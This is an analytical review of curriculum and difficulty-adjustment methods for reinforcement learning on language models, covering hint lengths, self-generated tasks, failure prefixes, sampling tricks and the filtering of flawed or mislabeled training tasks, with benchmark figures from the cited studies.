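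One test used ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that its developers had already trained for over 20,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems, until its scores leveled off. Training on all 400 environments raised its average over six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours, while continuing the original training raised it by 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU hours. This shows that new tasks can help a model that has stopped improving on its old ones. But the two runs differed both in the kinds of task they used and in whether the difficulty adapted to the model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from adjusting the difficulty.

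### A staircase that only goes up

Psychophysicists, who study how sensations depend on physical stimuli, have used a similar rule for decades, called the up-down method or staircase. In a hearing test, the examiner plays a tone, then makes the next one quieter if the listener hears it and louder if not. The volume soon moves up and down around the level that the listener hears half the time.

*Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) describes versions of the staircase that settle at other success rates. One makes the test harder only after two successes in a row, and easier after any failure. Lecture slides by Tan and Pizlo explain that this rule settles where a harder and an easier move are equally likely. If p is the success rate, the chance of two successes in a row, p², must then be one half, so p is 0.707. Requiring four successes in a row gives 0.841. By the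 same reasoning, a staircase that settles near RLVE's 90% would require six or seven.

RLVE never lowers the difficulty, so accuracy doesn't settle at 90% or any other rate. The top level rises until the policy's accuracy there is below 90%, which could be 85% or 5%. If the next level is far too hard, the policy still gets three quarters of its tasks from the levels below, which it recently mastered. But if the policy gets worse across the whole range, the trainer can't return to easier levels, as a staircase would.

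Without downward steps, repeated checks also give a policy more chances to advance by luck. If all problems at a level are equally hard, a policy with a true accuracy of 85% passes about 4% of checks, so it has about an even chance of advancing within 16 checks. At 80%, it passes only about one check in a thousand. The top level may therefore rise slightly too early.

A generator could easily use a two-way rule that raises the difficulty one level after each success and lowers it one level after each failure. This would keep the pass rate near one half. The training reward would then stay flat however much the policy improved, so the trainer would have to track progress by the difficulty level, just as an examiner uses the volume to find a listener's hearing threshold.

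### Setting the length of a hint

A fixed collection of problems has no difficulty setting, but a trainer with worked solutions can make a hard problem easier by revealing the first few steps. SEELE, a method from Li and colleagues, keeps the pass rate near one half this way.

It starts from the three-parameter IRT model and assumes that difficulty falls steadily as the hint gets longer. If f is the fraction of the solution revealed, a(θ − b) becomes k(f + m), and the curve is

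accuracy = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−k(f + m)))

Here k is how sharply accuracy rises with the length of the hint, m combines the policy's ability with the problem's original difficulty, and c is the floor of the curve. Setting the accuracy to one half and solving for f gives

f = ln(1 − 2c)/k − m

For example, with k = 10, m = −0.4 and c = 0.1, f is 0.38. For a five-step solution, this rounds to revealing two steps, which gives a predicted accuracy of 55%. Revealing one step would give 21%, and three steps 89%. So rounding can change the accuracy a lot, and on a problem with one decisive step, no hint may give an accuracy close to 50%.

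SEELE fits a separate curve for every problem while it generates the rollouts.

1. In the first round, the policy gets all but the last step of the solution and makes eight attempts.
2. The trainer fits the curve to the result. It also adds two artificial points, 0% accuracy with no hint and 100% with the full solution, unless it has already tested those lengths.
3. It solves the curve for 50%, and the policy makes eight more attempts with the new hint.
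4. After four rounds, GRPO trains on all 32 rollouts. The next time the problem comes up, the first round uses the last hint length.

Accuracy in the third and fourth rounds was close to 50% for most of training, but GRPO compares rollouts that had different hints. If all eight rollouts with a long hint succeed and all eight with a short one fail, the advantages are nonzero only because the hints differ. On average, those advantages push the policy in no particular direction and only add noise. The effective prompt ratio can therefore make SEELE's groups look more useful than they are.

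Li and colleagues trained on 22,000 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed in all eight attempts, with worked solutions by DeepSeek-V3. The table shows the average score of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 18.5 |
| Plain GRPO, no hints | 24.2 |
| Always one step revealed | 24.0 |
| Always two, three or four steps revealed | 31.5 to 31.7 |
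| Random number of steps | 32.1 |
| Chosen with a straight line | 33.1 |
| Chosen with the IRT curve (SEELE) | 34.2 |

SEELE scored 10 points above plain GRPO, but a fixed three-step hint already gave 7.5 of them. Adapting the hint to each problem added the other 2.5, including 1.1 from using an IRT curve instead of a straight line. The curve fit the data much better, though, explaining 93% of the variation in accuracy between hint lengths, compared with 69% for the line.

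SEELE's advantage over plain GRPO was smaller for stronger models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 59.0 with SEELE and 55.7 with plain GRPO, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 68.5 and 67.5. This makes sense because hints can only make problems easier. If the policy already solves a problem, SEELE becomes plain GRPO. To make a solved problem harder, the trainer needs to start the model from something other than a hint, such as part of a failed attempt.

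Li and colleagues also tried target accuracies from 25% to 75%. A target of 50% worked best, and scores fell gradually and about equally on either side. This is better evidence for a 50% target than the experiments by Bae and colleagues or Gao and colleagues, because every run used the same underlying problems. It is still imperfect, because a higher target also means longer hints, which leave the policy less of the reasoning to practice.

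### Models that write the tasks

A language model can write new tasks for the policy and earn a reward when their difficulty is right. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) start two copies of one model. The Challenger writes mathematics questions and the Solver answers each of them ten times. No answer key exists, so the Solver's most common answer serves as the key. If a share s of the answers agrees with it, the Challenger earns

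1 − 2|s − 1/2|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is highest when five of the ten answers agree. The Solver then trains on new questions for which three to seven answers agreed.

Agreement measures the Solver's consistency, so a bad question can get the same score as a hard one. A question with two equally natural readings could split the answers evenly and earn the Challenger the full reward. Huang and colleagues note that very low agreement often points to an ambiguous or badly posed question. Their filter removes questions with very low agreement but keeps those with an even split.

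VentureBeat reports that the share of correct keys, judged against a stronger model such as GPT-4, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Qwen3-4B-Base still improved during those rounds, from 42.6 to 49.1 on average over seven mathematics benchmarks. In the fourth round, its average fell to 46.5. Smaller models peaked earlier. Wrong keys are a plausible cause of the decline, but these results don't prove it.

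*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids wrong answer keys by using short programs as tasks. One model proposes a program and an input, Python runs the program, and the same model then has to predict the output. In other tasks, it has to infer a missing input or the program itself. For proposing a task, the model earns 1 minus its own success rate at solving it, or zero if it always succeeds or always fails.

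They describe this as rewarding moderate difficulty, though a task with one success in eight attempts earns 0.875 and one with four earns only 0.5. Very hard tasks are still a poor bet, because they often produce no success at all. For a true pass rate p and eight attempts, the expected reward is

1 − p − (1 − p)^8

which is highest at a pass rate of about 0.26. The proposer therefore has a reason to write harder tasks than R-Zero's Challenger. Running the code guarantees that the answer is right, but it can't show whether the program is worth understanding. A pointless tangle of operations earns as much as an elegant algorithm with the same success rate.

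*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) starts from real requests, such as writing an email, whose answers a program can't check. A judge model scores each response against a list of criteria. Before every pass through the data, a tutor model compares two of the policy's responses to each request. If they are equally good and neither has a meaningful weakness, the tutor adds one requirement to the request and matching criteria to the list. It never removes a requirement, so difficulty only goes up, as in RLVE.

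With Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and Qwen3-8B as both tutor and judge, the average over five measures of instruction following was 51.96, compared with 50.51 for training on the original requests. Adding a requirement to every request and rewriting the requests completely both worked worse than adding requirements only where the tutor detected no difference. These gains are small, and the reported standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3 points cover repeated evaluations but not variation between training runs.

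One of their examples shows how a task can become harder for a bad reason. The original request was for a friendly email to an employee, mentioning that company policy requires a doctor's note for absences over two days. Every response scored 100. The tutor then added a requirement to name the specific policy, though the request doesn't give the name. The average fell to 92.5 and the scores now differed, so the task produced a training signal again. But a response with the placeholder "[Company Policy Name]" scored 100, while one that told the employee to consult a supervisor scored 60. The requirement therefore mainly teaches the model being trained to fill a gap in the expected format, and perhaps to invent a name. Two judge models rated over 96% of the added requirements as preserving the intent of the request, but a requirement can do that and still depend on information the model being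 trained doesn't have.

### Does a higher level mean a better skill?

Zeng and colleagues designed their levels so that a policy that can solve the harder problems can also solve the easier ones. For example, a policy that can sort any list of 21 numbers can sort any list of 20, because adding a smallest number at the front doesn't change the order of the rest. This ensures that difficulty rises with the level, but the policy may be improving only at a narrow skill.

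Suppose the policy makes an independent mistake on each number with the same small probability. To sort 90% of lists correctly, its error rate per number can be at most 1.3% with 8 numbers and 0.5% with 20. Moving from level 10 to level 20 then requires fewer mistakes per number, but no new method. Making fewer mistakes is useful because a single one can ruin a long solution, but a policy could probably learn to do this from many kinds of task, and sorting longer lists is unlikely to teach it much else.

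The experiments in *RLVE* support this view. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments and tested them on the same 50 unfamiliar ones. All four models did better with more environments, even though a single environment can produce unlimited problems at any level. Variety therefore adds something that higher levels alone do not. It also takes a lot of work, because people wrote all 400 environments by hand. Zeng and colleagues tried having leading language models write them, but the resulting environments were often ambiguous or had unreliable checkers. Newer models may well write better ones.

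A trainer can test a difficulty level the way a test designer tests a question, by having models of different strength attempt problems at every level. Models that are stronger on other tasks should keep succeeding at levels where weaker ones fail. If all the models fail at the same point, the level may be measuring something else, such as the limit on response length. Passing this test shows that the level separates stronger models from weaker ones, but only training at higher levels and measuring performance on held-out tasks can show whether the skill carries over.

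## Can solved tasks still teach a model?

When a model already solves nearly all of its training tasks, the tasks need to become harder. A trainer can make a task harder without changing the question by starting the model partway through one of its own failed attempts. These attempts are usually available, because a model that solves a task 99% of the time still fails about once in a hundred tries.

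Kim and colleagues ran their small model on the 7,500 MATH tasks, with 128 rollouts per task. It never failed on 2,455 tasks and failed one to seven times on another 2,147. For those 2,147 tasks, an ordinary group of 16 rollouts contains a failure only 12% to 59% of the time. The model may also fail on some of the 2,455 tasks, but too rarely to show up in 128 rollouts.

### Starting from a mistake

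Kim and colleagues call their method failure-prefix conditioning. A *prefix* is the beginning of a rollout, up to some cut.

1. For each of the 2,147 tasks, the trainer takes one failed rollout.
2. It cuts the rollout at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length, which gives nine prefixes.
3. The policy continues 32 times from each prefix, and the trainer records how often it still reaches the right answer. The pass rate usually falls as the prefix gets longer, because the policy tends to follow its earlier mistake.
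4. The trainer keeps the prefix with a pass rate closest to 50%, where the rewards vary most.
5. Training then proceeds as usual, except that the policy gets the question together with the prefix and has to continue from there. The prefix counts as part of the question, so the update applies only to the new text.

It does little harm here if the checker mistakenly marks a correct answer as a failed rollout. The policy would usually finish it correctly again, and a group of all-correct answers causes no update.

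The table shows average scores over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training tasks | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.6 |
| The 2,147 saturated tasks, untreated | 40.7 |
| All 7,500 MATH tasks | 40.9 |
| The 2,898 unsaturated MATH tasks | 41.7 |
| Unsaturated tasks plus failure prefixes | 42.3 |
| 2,147 new tasks of medium difficulty | 44.0 |
| Failure prefixes, target 75% | 43.9 |
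| Failure prefixes, target 25% | 44.2 |
| Failure prefixes, target 50% | 44.5 |

Tasks from which the model had learned almost nothing raised its average score by 3.9 points once it started from the openings of its own failed answers, called failure prefixes. New tasks raised the average about as much. The half-point lead of failure prefixes over new tasks shouldn't count for much, because the new tasks need longer answers and the 8,000-token limit cut some of them off. With a 12,000-token limit, training on new tasks brought the average to 44.4. Training with failure prefixes brought it to 44.3 when the prefix counted toward the original limit.

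The choice of target also made little difference, which fits the broad peak the theory predicts around 50%. Kim and colleagues therefore tried cutting every failed rollout at a fixed share of its length, without measuring pass rates. Cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% gave averages of 43.9, 44.3 and 44.1.

It is harder to explain why adding the unsaturated tasks lowered the average from 44.5 to 42.3, even though those tasks helped slightly on their own. Kim and colleagues suggest that many of them soon became saturated. But the starting model succeeded in 82.6% of its attempts on the whole pool, which implies an average pass rate of 0.56 to 0.59 on the unsaturated tasks. They weren't especially easy on average, though they may have included many that were nearly solved and many that were hopeless. The drop matters in practice because an ordinary training run would keep its unsaturated tasks.

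### What the model learns from its mistakes

To see what had changed, Kim and colleagues chose 131 MATH500 problems that every model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They then had each model continue from the first 30% of one of its own wrong attempts and, separately, from the first 30% of a correct one.

| Trained on | No prefix | After a wrong start | After a correct start |
|---|---|---|---|
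| Nothing (starting model) | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Medium tasks | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failure prefixes, target 50% | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

The model trained on failure prefixes recovered from wrong starts much more often. Training on medium tasks produced nearly the same accuracy without a prefix, but not this ability to recover. However, the failure-prefix model made less use of correct starts. Kim and colleagues call this trade-off mild, and overall accuracy did rise, but accuracy from a correct start fell almost five points from the starting model's, to 65.5%. Both changes would follow if the model had learned to rely less on its earlier steps, whether they were right or wrong. That is useful for a model that often makes early mistakes, but probably less so as those mistakes become rarer.

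Failed prefixes also have less theoretical support than correct ones. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) proves that training from the beginnings of correct solutions doesn't change which policy is best on the original tasks, provided that a policy of the same kind could have written those solutions. The theorem doesn't cover failed attempts. A perfect policy would never make these mistakes, so how it behaves after them has no effect on its score. Practice at recovering from them helps only if it carries over to mistakes the policy still makes.

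Failed prefixes also go out of date. In Kim and colleagues' main run, the average peaked at step 600, and another 600 steps on the same prefixes didn't improve it. They then ran the step-600 model 128 times on every MATH task and built new prefixes from its failures. This raised the peak by 0.5 points to 45.0, or by 0.3 points to 44.8 with a fixed cut, though differences this small between the best checkpoints of single runs could be noise. But the number of tasks with one to seven failures had hardly changed, at 2,124, so rare failures weren't running out.

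Finding the failures took 3.32 billion tokens, and choosing the prefixes took another 1.94 billion. The first figure falls to 0.64 billion if the trainer begins with 16 rollouts per task, continues only on tasks with a perfect score, and stops at the first failure. Using a fixed cut eliminates the tokens spent choosing prefixes. Kim and colleagues tested only one small model and only mathematics, where harder tasks were still easy to find. They haven't tested the method on much stronger models, where it would be most valuable.

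### Failures that turn up during training

A trainer can avoid the search by using the failures that ordinary training already produces. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Prefix Sampling, a method designed mainly for coding agents. These agents fix software by reading files, editing code and running tests over many steps, so their rollouts take a long time to generate.

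The policy makes eight attempts at each task. If six or seven succeed, the trainer saves the beginning of a failed attempt, and the policy later makes eight new attempts from there. If one or two succeed, the trainer instead saves the beginning of a successful attempt, which works like a hint. For a coding agent, restoring the saved state means rerunning the same edits and commands. The update leaves out these replayed steps.

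The trainer adjusts how much of a failed attempt it replays, using a separate running average of the new pass rates for each starting number of successes. If the average for groups that started with seven successes rises above 0.53, the trainer replays 5 percentage points more of the failed attempt. If the average falls below 0.47, it replays 5 points less.

On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, Qwen3-14B matched its comparison run's best score of 27.4% at step 170 instead of step 300, in half the time. Its own best score was 29.5%. Qwen3-32B roughly matched its comparison run's best score in about two thirds of the time.

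In an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the training score peaked at step 211 without replay, at step 186 with only the helpful prefixes, and at step 110 when prefixes that make easy tasks harder were also used. The peak of a noisy curve is a rough measure, but the difference between steps 186 and 110 suggests that making easy tasks harder contributed a lot to the earlier peak.

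Replay came close to the target pass rate on average but often missed it in individual groups. Groups that started with seven successes had a mean pass rate of 0.515 after replay, against a target of 0.5. But across all replayed groups, only 29% had three to five successes, and 27% still had all eight or none. If every group had a true pass rate of 0.5, those shares would be 71% and 0.8%. Some prefixes evidently left the task as easy as before, while others made it nearly impossible. Using one length setting for many tasks can't correct this.

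Prefix Sampling also has few groups to use once a task is saturated, because it discards perfect ones. At a pass rate of 0.99, about 92% of groups are perfect and 8% have six or seven successes. The method therefore suits tasks that are becoming too easy, while Kim and colleagues' search can use tasks that models have almost stopped learning from in ordinary training.

Both methods recover information about correctness because the checker still grades every new attempt and the advantages reflect differences between right and wrong answers.

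### Making the policy less predictable

A model's pass rate on a task depends on both its policy and the rule used to sample words from the policy's probabilities. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore defines success probability for each combination of task and sampling rule. If the usual rule almost always leads to a correct answer, a more random one may produce some failures. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, according to a task's history.

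*Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a more selective rule, Constrained Uniform Top-K Sampling (CUTS). After the first five tokens of a rollout, CUTS takes the five most probable next tokens, drops any with a probability below 3%, and picks one of the rest with equal probability. If the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 90%, 6% and 3%, each has a one-in-three chance under CUTS. Eight of the 16 rollouts in each group use CUTS, and the other eight use ordinary sampling.

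Suppose all eight ordinary rollouts succeed but only six of the eight CUTS rollouts do. The two failures give the group a training signal, which it probably wouldn't have had without CUTS.

GRPO's advantages depend only on differences in reward, so the contrast between the two kinds of rollout can't restore the signal when every answer is correct. Liang and colleagues also claim that it does, but their own formula for the variance shows that it doesn't. The method works on a solved task only if the unusual choices cause some failures.

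The checker's verdicts on these rollouts are real, but some are for solutions the policy would hardly ever write. In the example above, CUTS picks the third token about 11 times as often as the policy would. The update treats that token as if the policy had sampled it, so rare choices get too much weight. Liang and colleagues argue that the 3% limit and the clipping of large updates keep this bias small, but they acknowledge that they have no theory of the long-run effect. Clipping limits how far one update can move the policy, but it doesn't correct for how often CUTS picks a token.

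The results on easy tasks are still impressive. After training on MATH, Qwen3-4B scored 41.7% on AIME 2025 with CUTS and 26.6% with plain GRPO. Qwen3-1.7B scored 28.1% and 22.8%, respectively. These scores may slightly overstate the gain from CUTS, because its default settings were the ones with the best single-attempt scores on this same benchmark. But every other setting tested on the 4B model also beat plain GRPO by more than eight points.

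Part of the gain may come from recovering abilities the model already had. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3 with its long "thinking" mode off, and the untrained 4B model already scored 42.1% with that mode on. Answers grew from about 1,200 tokens to over 1,800 during training with CUTS but stayed near 1,200 with plain GRPO, so much of the improvement could come from learning to reason at greater length.

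Training on harder tasks still worked better. The same model trained on *DAPO*'s tasks scored 54.1% with plain GRPO and 56.0% with CUTS. So CUTS added 15.1 points on the easy collection but only 1.9 on the hard one, and the best result from easy tasks was more than 12 points below plain GRPO on hard ones.

### Rewarding success without any failures

The methods above all need at least one failed rollout. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, propose a method that doesn't, called RL-ZVP. When every rollout in a group is correct, it gives each token the advantage

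A = αH

where H is the entropy at that position, which is higher the more undecided the policy was about the next token, and α is usually 0.1. A token chosen at an entropy of 2 gets an advantage of 0.2, and an almost certain one gets nearly nothing. When every rollout is wrong, all advantages are negative or zero, with smaller penalties at undecided positions.

It may seem natural that a policy should get a reward for being right, whether or not it also made mistakes. But on a task that the policy always solves, these rewards cancel out on average. Let π(v) be the probability of token v at some position. Reinforcing v pushes the weights in the direction ∇ln π(v), where ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to the weights. The policy picks v with probability π(v), so the average push is

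H × (sum over v of π(v)∇ln π(v)) = H × (sum over v of ∇π(v)) = H × ∇1 = 0

When the policy always succeeds, the average push is zero because the token probabilities always add up to 1. Weighting by entropy doesn't change this, since H has the same value whichever token the policy picks. (This ignores clipping and the division by rollout length.) If the policy sometimes fails, the average push is not exactly zero, because perfect groups leave out the failures. RL-ZVP may therefore recover some information from tasks with pass rates around 0.9, but little from fully saturated ones.

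Individual updates are still not zero. They raise the probability of whichever tokens the policy happened to pick. This should make the policy more confident in its habits, and Le and colleagues report that entropy fell steadily. On solved tasks, RL-ZVP mostly replaces the objective of correctness with one of confidence. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that excessive positive advantages cause overfitting to familiar patterns and limit exploration.

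Le and colleagues nevertheless report clear gains. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on MATH, the average over six benchmarks was 33.9 with RL-ZVP, 31.1 with plain GRPO and 32.9 with dynamic sampling, which used about 2.5 times as many rollouts. For an 8-billion-parameter model, RL-ZVP raised the average from 49.9 to 55.1. This model initially solved only about 2% of its tasks, so its early training signal came almost entirely from groups with no successes.

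To isolate the effect of solved tasks, they removed the all-correct groups from the smaller model's training, and the average over three benchmarks fell from 49.9 to 47.3. About nine tenths of this drop came from AMC23, where the difference was about three of 40 problems. Giving every token the same advantage, without using entropy, produced 46.9, close to plain GRPO's 46.8. The results also depended heavily on α. Halving it to 0.05 removed the whole gain, and raising it to 0.3 lowered the score below plain GRPO's.

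Entropy identifies important positions. Yu and colleagues replaced the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in a model's solutions, and accuracy fell more than 3.5 times as much as when they replaced the 5% with the lowest. But high entropy at a position doesn't show whether the policy picked a good token there. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) makes the same point by calling entropy "unsigned".

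Xu, Liu and colleagues (*Beyond Entropy*, 2026) tested RL-ZVP by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on groups with identical rewards. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, averaged over seven benchmarks, fell from 62.3% to 61.3%. The drop is small and comes from a single run, and the measure penalizes a policy for losing variety. Their own method reached 64.5%. It shows the model the reference answer and measures how much this changes the probability of each token the model wrote. Tokens that become more probable get a positive advantage, and the others get a negative one.

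That adds new information about correctness, but again it should add little on solved tasks. In Xu and colleagues' theory, the ideal signal for a token is ln(g/Z), where Z is the chance of reaching a correct answer before the token and g is the chance after it. On a saturated task, both are close to 1 for almost every token, so the signal is close to 0. The gain may therefore have come mainly from the tasks the model always failed, or from imitating the style of answers written with the reference in view.

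### What happens to solved tasks that leave the pool?

Most training teams drop solved tasks, so the policy may forget how to solve them. The policy learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed, so keeping solved tasks in the pool matters only if the policy gets worse at them. If the pass rate on a task slips from 1 to 0.9, 57% of groups of eight contain a failure. GRPO then begins to correct the decline, but only if the task is still in the pool.

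*Curriculum Learning for Countdown Reasoning in RL Fine-Tuning*, a Stanford student report by Li, describes what looks like severe forgetting in a small model trained on arithmetic puzzles with three or four numbers. The model ended up solving 74.2% of the three-number puzzles with uniform sampling, but 54.9% with a sampler that favored pass rates near one half and rarely returned to solved puzzles. A schedule that started with easy puzzles and kept them in the pool reached 76.8%.

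But these are the final scores of separate runs, so they don't show that the model ever solved more three-number puzzles and then lost the ability. Its overall accuracy rose from 30.6% to 39.3% during the adaptive run. The model from that run also did worse on the harder puzzles than the model from the uniform run, so it may simply have learned less. The test had only 50 puzzles, and each method had one run.

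Kim and colleagues' experiments give some evidence against serious forgetting. Training on only the unsaturated MATH tasks, with all 4,602 solved ones removed, gave 86.0 on MATH500, compared with 84.5 for the full pool. Even training on medium tasks from another collection raised the score from 83.5 to 85.7. An average can hide losses on particular kinds of problem, and Bae and colleagues saw a small drop on the easiest MATH500 level after filtering. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives more weight to tasks with low success rates and finds that this particularly helps training from scratch.

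The skills most at risk may be those that the training tasks don't cover. In three ordinary GRPO runs on MATH by Xu and colleagues, the share of GPQA science questions that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 70.5% to an average of 61.2%. Keeping solved mathematics tasks in those runs evidently didn't protect the model's performance on science questions.

None of these experiments removes solved tasks, measures them again later and tests whether bringing them back helps. Until someone runs that experiment, occasional checks are a sensible precaution. One rollout on each of 512 randomly chosen solved tasks should produce about 5 failures if their average pass rate is still 0.99, and about 26 if it has fallen to 0.95. The 512 rollouts are only a sixteenth of those in one *DAPO* batch, and any failures can supply new prefixes for training.

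## Which of the tasks a model still fails are worth keeping?

Once most of a pool is saturated, the training signal comes from the tasks the model still fails. Some of these are hard but learnable, while others have a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or an unreliable checker. Unlike pass rates, discrimination can often separate the two groups, because it compares how weaker and stronger models do on the same task.

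The table shows three invented tasks that the current policy passes about half the time. In the one-parameter model, the weaker model is two units of ability below the policy and the stronger one is two units above.

| Task | Weaker model | Current policy | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, at the edge of the policy's skill | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Easy, but the checker rejects half of all right answers | 44% | 49% | 50% |
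| Wrong answer key that matches a common mistake | 88% | 50% | 12% |

A question with two equally natural readings would look much like the second row if the answer key accepted only one of them. All three tasks give GRPO mixed groups with large advantages, and a filter that keeps tasks with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8 would keep them all, even though training on the second rewards luck and training on the third reinforces the mistake.

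A checker that occasionally rejects correct answers does more harm on tasks the policy has nearly mastered, because GRPO penalizes a lone failure heavily.

### Flawed tasks pile up at the ceiling

Suppose 30 of 1,000 tasks are flawed and never saturate. Once the policy has mastered 95% of the 970 sound tasks, about 48 of those remain unsaturated. If the trainer then keeps only unsaturated tasks, 38% of them are flawed.

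| Sound tasks mastered | Unsaturated tasks left | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 3% |
| 50% | 515 | 6% |
| 80% | 224 | 13% |
| 95% | 79 | 38% |
| 99% | 40 | 76% |

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives the general formula for the flawed share of the tasks that survive the filter. It is πc/f, where π is the flawed share of all tasks, c is the share of flawed tasks that survive, and f is the share of all tasks that survive. In the illustration, c is 1, and f is 0.079 at 95% mastery.

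Guo measured the effect on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that people have relabeled twice. Of the original labels, 11.1% were wrong. Among the 1,892 images where none of the 66 classifiers matched the original label, 61% of the labels were wrong. But this group contained only about a fifth of all the wrongly labeled images, because at least one classifier usually gave the same wrong label. If only a fifth of the flawed tasks in the illustration stayed unsaturated, the pool at 95% mastery would be 11% flawed instead of 38%, which is still almost four times the original share.

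Coding benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports an audit of the 27.6% of that benchmark's tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. The best models scored 80.9%, so flawed tests could account for most of the remaining failures. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but the company's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

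### How much harm flawed tasks do

The harm a flawed task does depends on whether the policy ever earns a reward on it. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong answer key *inactive* if the policy never produces that answer and *active* if it sometimes does. Training on a task with an inactive key wastes rollouts, but with an active key it rewards the policy for a mistake.

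Unsolvable tasks can lower performance even if they only waste training effort. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics tasks after replacing some of the answer keys with strings the model would hardly ever write. The average score over six benchmarks was 44.5 with a tenth of the keys replaced and 36.1 with half replaced. Part of the drop probably comes from having only 400 tasks with correct keys instead of 720.

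In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied active keys by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own wrong answers. Its accuracy was 8.5% to 10% lower than after training on correct keys, and 1.5% lower when a tenth of the keys were wrong. They also showed that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one widely used set were right, which casts doubt on some earlier findings that wrong keys do little harm.

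With half the answer keys wrong, all five modified training algorithms tested, including *DAPO* with its dynamic sampling, stayed 3.1% to 7.3% below plain GRPO with correct keys. Dynamic sampling can't remove a task if its wrong key marks some attempts in a group right and others wrong.

The model also earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the right ones, because it already tended to make those mistakes. Tasks with such keys can saturate and leave the pool, but only after the policy has learned the mistake. So not all flawed tasks are at the ceiling, and a trainer who waits for tasks to reach it before checking them will miss some of the most harmful ones.

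Ordinary human errors in tasks matter too. Zhu and Kang corrected errors in 372 of 600 tasks from BIRD, a collection that asks for database queries. Models trained on the corrected version were 5.7% to 12.1% more accurate. An error rate of 62% is extreme, so most task pools should gain less from correction.

The best evidence that checking tasks improves training comes from Zhang, Xu and colleagues' *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026). They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of software problems in which hidden tests decide the reward, and trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on sets of 512 tasks with matched difficulty. Over three runs each, models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than models trained on unaudited ones. Replacing only the never-solved tasks in the unaudited set brought no such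 gain. Those tasks had almost never produced a mixed group (one with both passing and failing attempts) anyway, whereas flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied a fifth of all mixed groups.

Tests can also accept wrong solutions. About a quarter of the distinct passing solutions in the audited set were wrong, at every level of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught a quarter of these, but the trained model's scores didn't detectably change.

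### Comparing a weak model with a strong one

At least two methods for selecting training tasks measure something close to discrimination, though they don't use the term. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, filtered tasks from six domains with a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a strong one, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Each attempted every task 16 times. If W is the weak model's pass rate and S the strong model's, they dropped a task when

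- W was at least 15/16, because the task was too easy;
- S was 0, because the task was probably ambiguous, mislabeled or unsuitable;
- W was greater than S, because the answer key was probably wrong.

In mathematics, they also dropped tasks with S of at least 0.75 and a gap S − W of at most 6/16. In science, where the checker was less reliable, they dropped every task with a gap below 0.5. This left 54,400 of 118,200 mathematics tasks and 3,600 of 31,700 science tasks.

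The gap S − W is the upper-lower discrimination index, computed from repeated attempts by two models instead of the answers of two groups of students. A negative value is suspicious in both settings. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the weak model memorized the flawed question and its wrong answer in earlier training.

How strict a given threshold is depends on the two models. In the one-parameter model, a gap of 0.5 is possible only if they are at least 2.2 units of ability apart, and then only for tasks about halfway between them. The index is also noisy with sixteen attempts. If the true pass rates are 0.5 and 0.6, the weak model comes out ahead about 23% of the time, so the filter drops a sound task. Cheng and colleagues report that difficulty filtering improved performance within a domain but harmed transfer to other domains.

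### Following the learning curve

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, compare a model with itself at different points in training. They used rewards recorded over several passes through 8,523 MATH tasks. If a task's average reward in pass k is r_k, and the average over all tasks is m_k, its score is

s = 1 − (sum over k of (r_k − m_k)²) / (sum over k of (1 − m_k)²)

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 1,389 tasks that scored above 0.6 gave an average of 58.1 over three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.0 for all 8,523 tasks and 49.4 for a random 1,389. Another subset, chosen for steady improvement, gave 54.9. The lead over the full set is too small to mean much, but matching it with a sixth of the tasks is useful. However, finding those tasks requires the rewards from training on the full set, so the method saves computation only if later runs reuse the selected tasks. The reward on these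 tasks also rose faster and approached 1, so this pool will probably saturate sooner.

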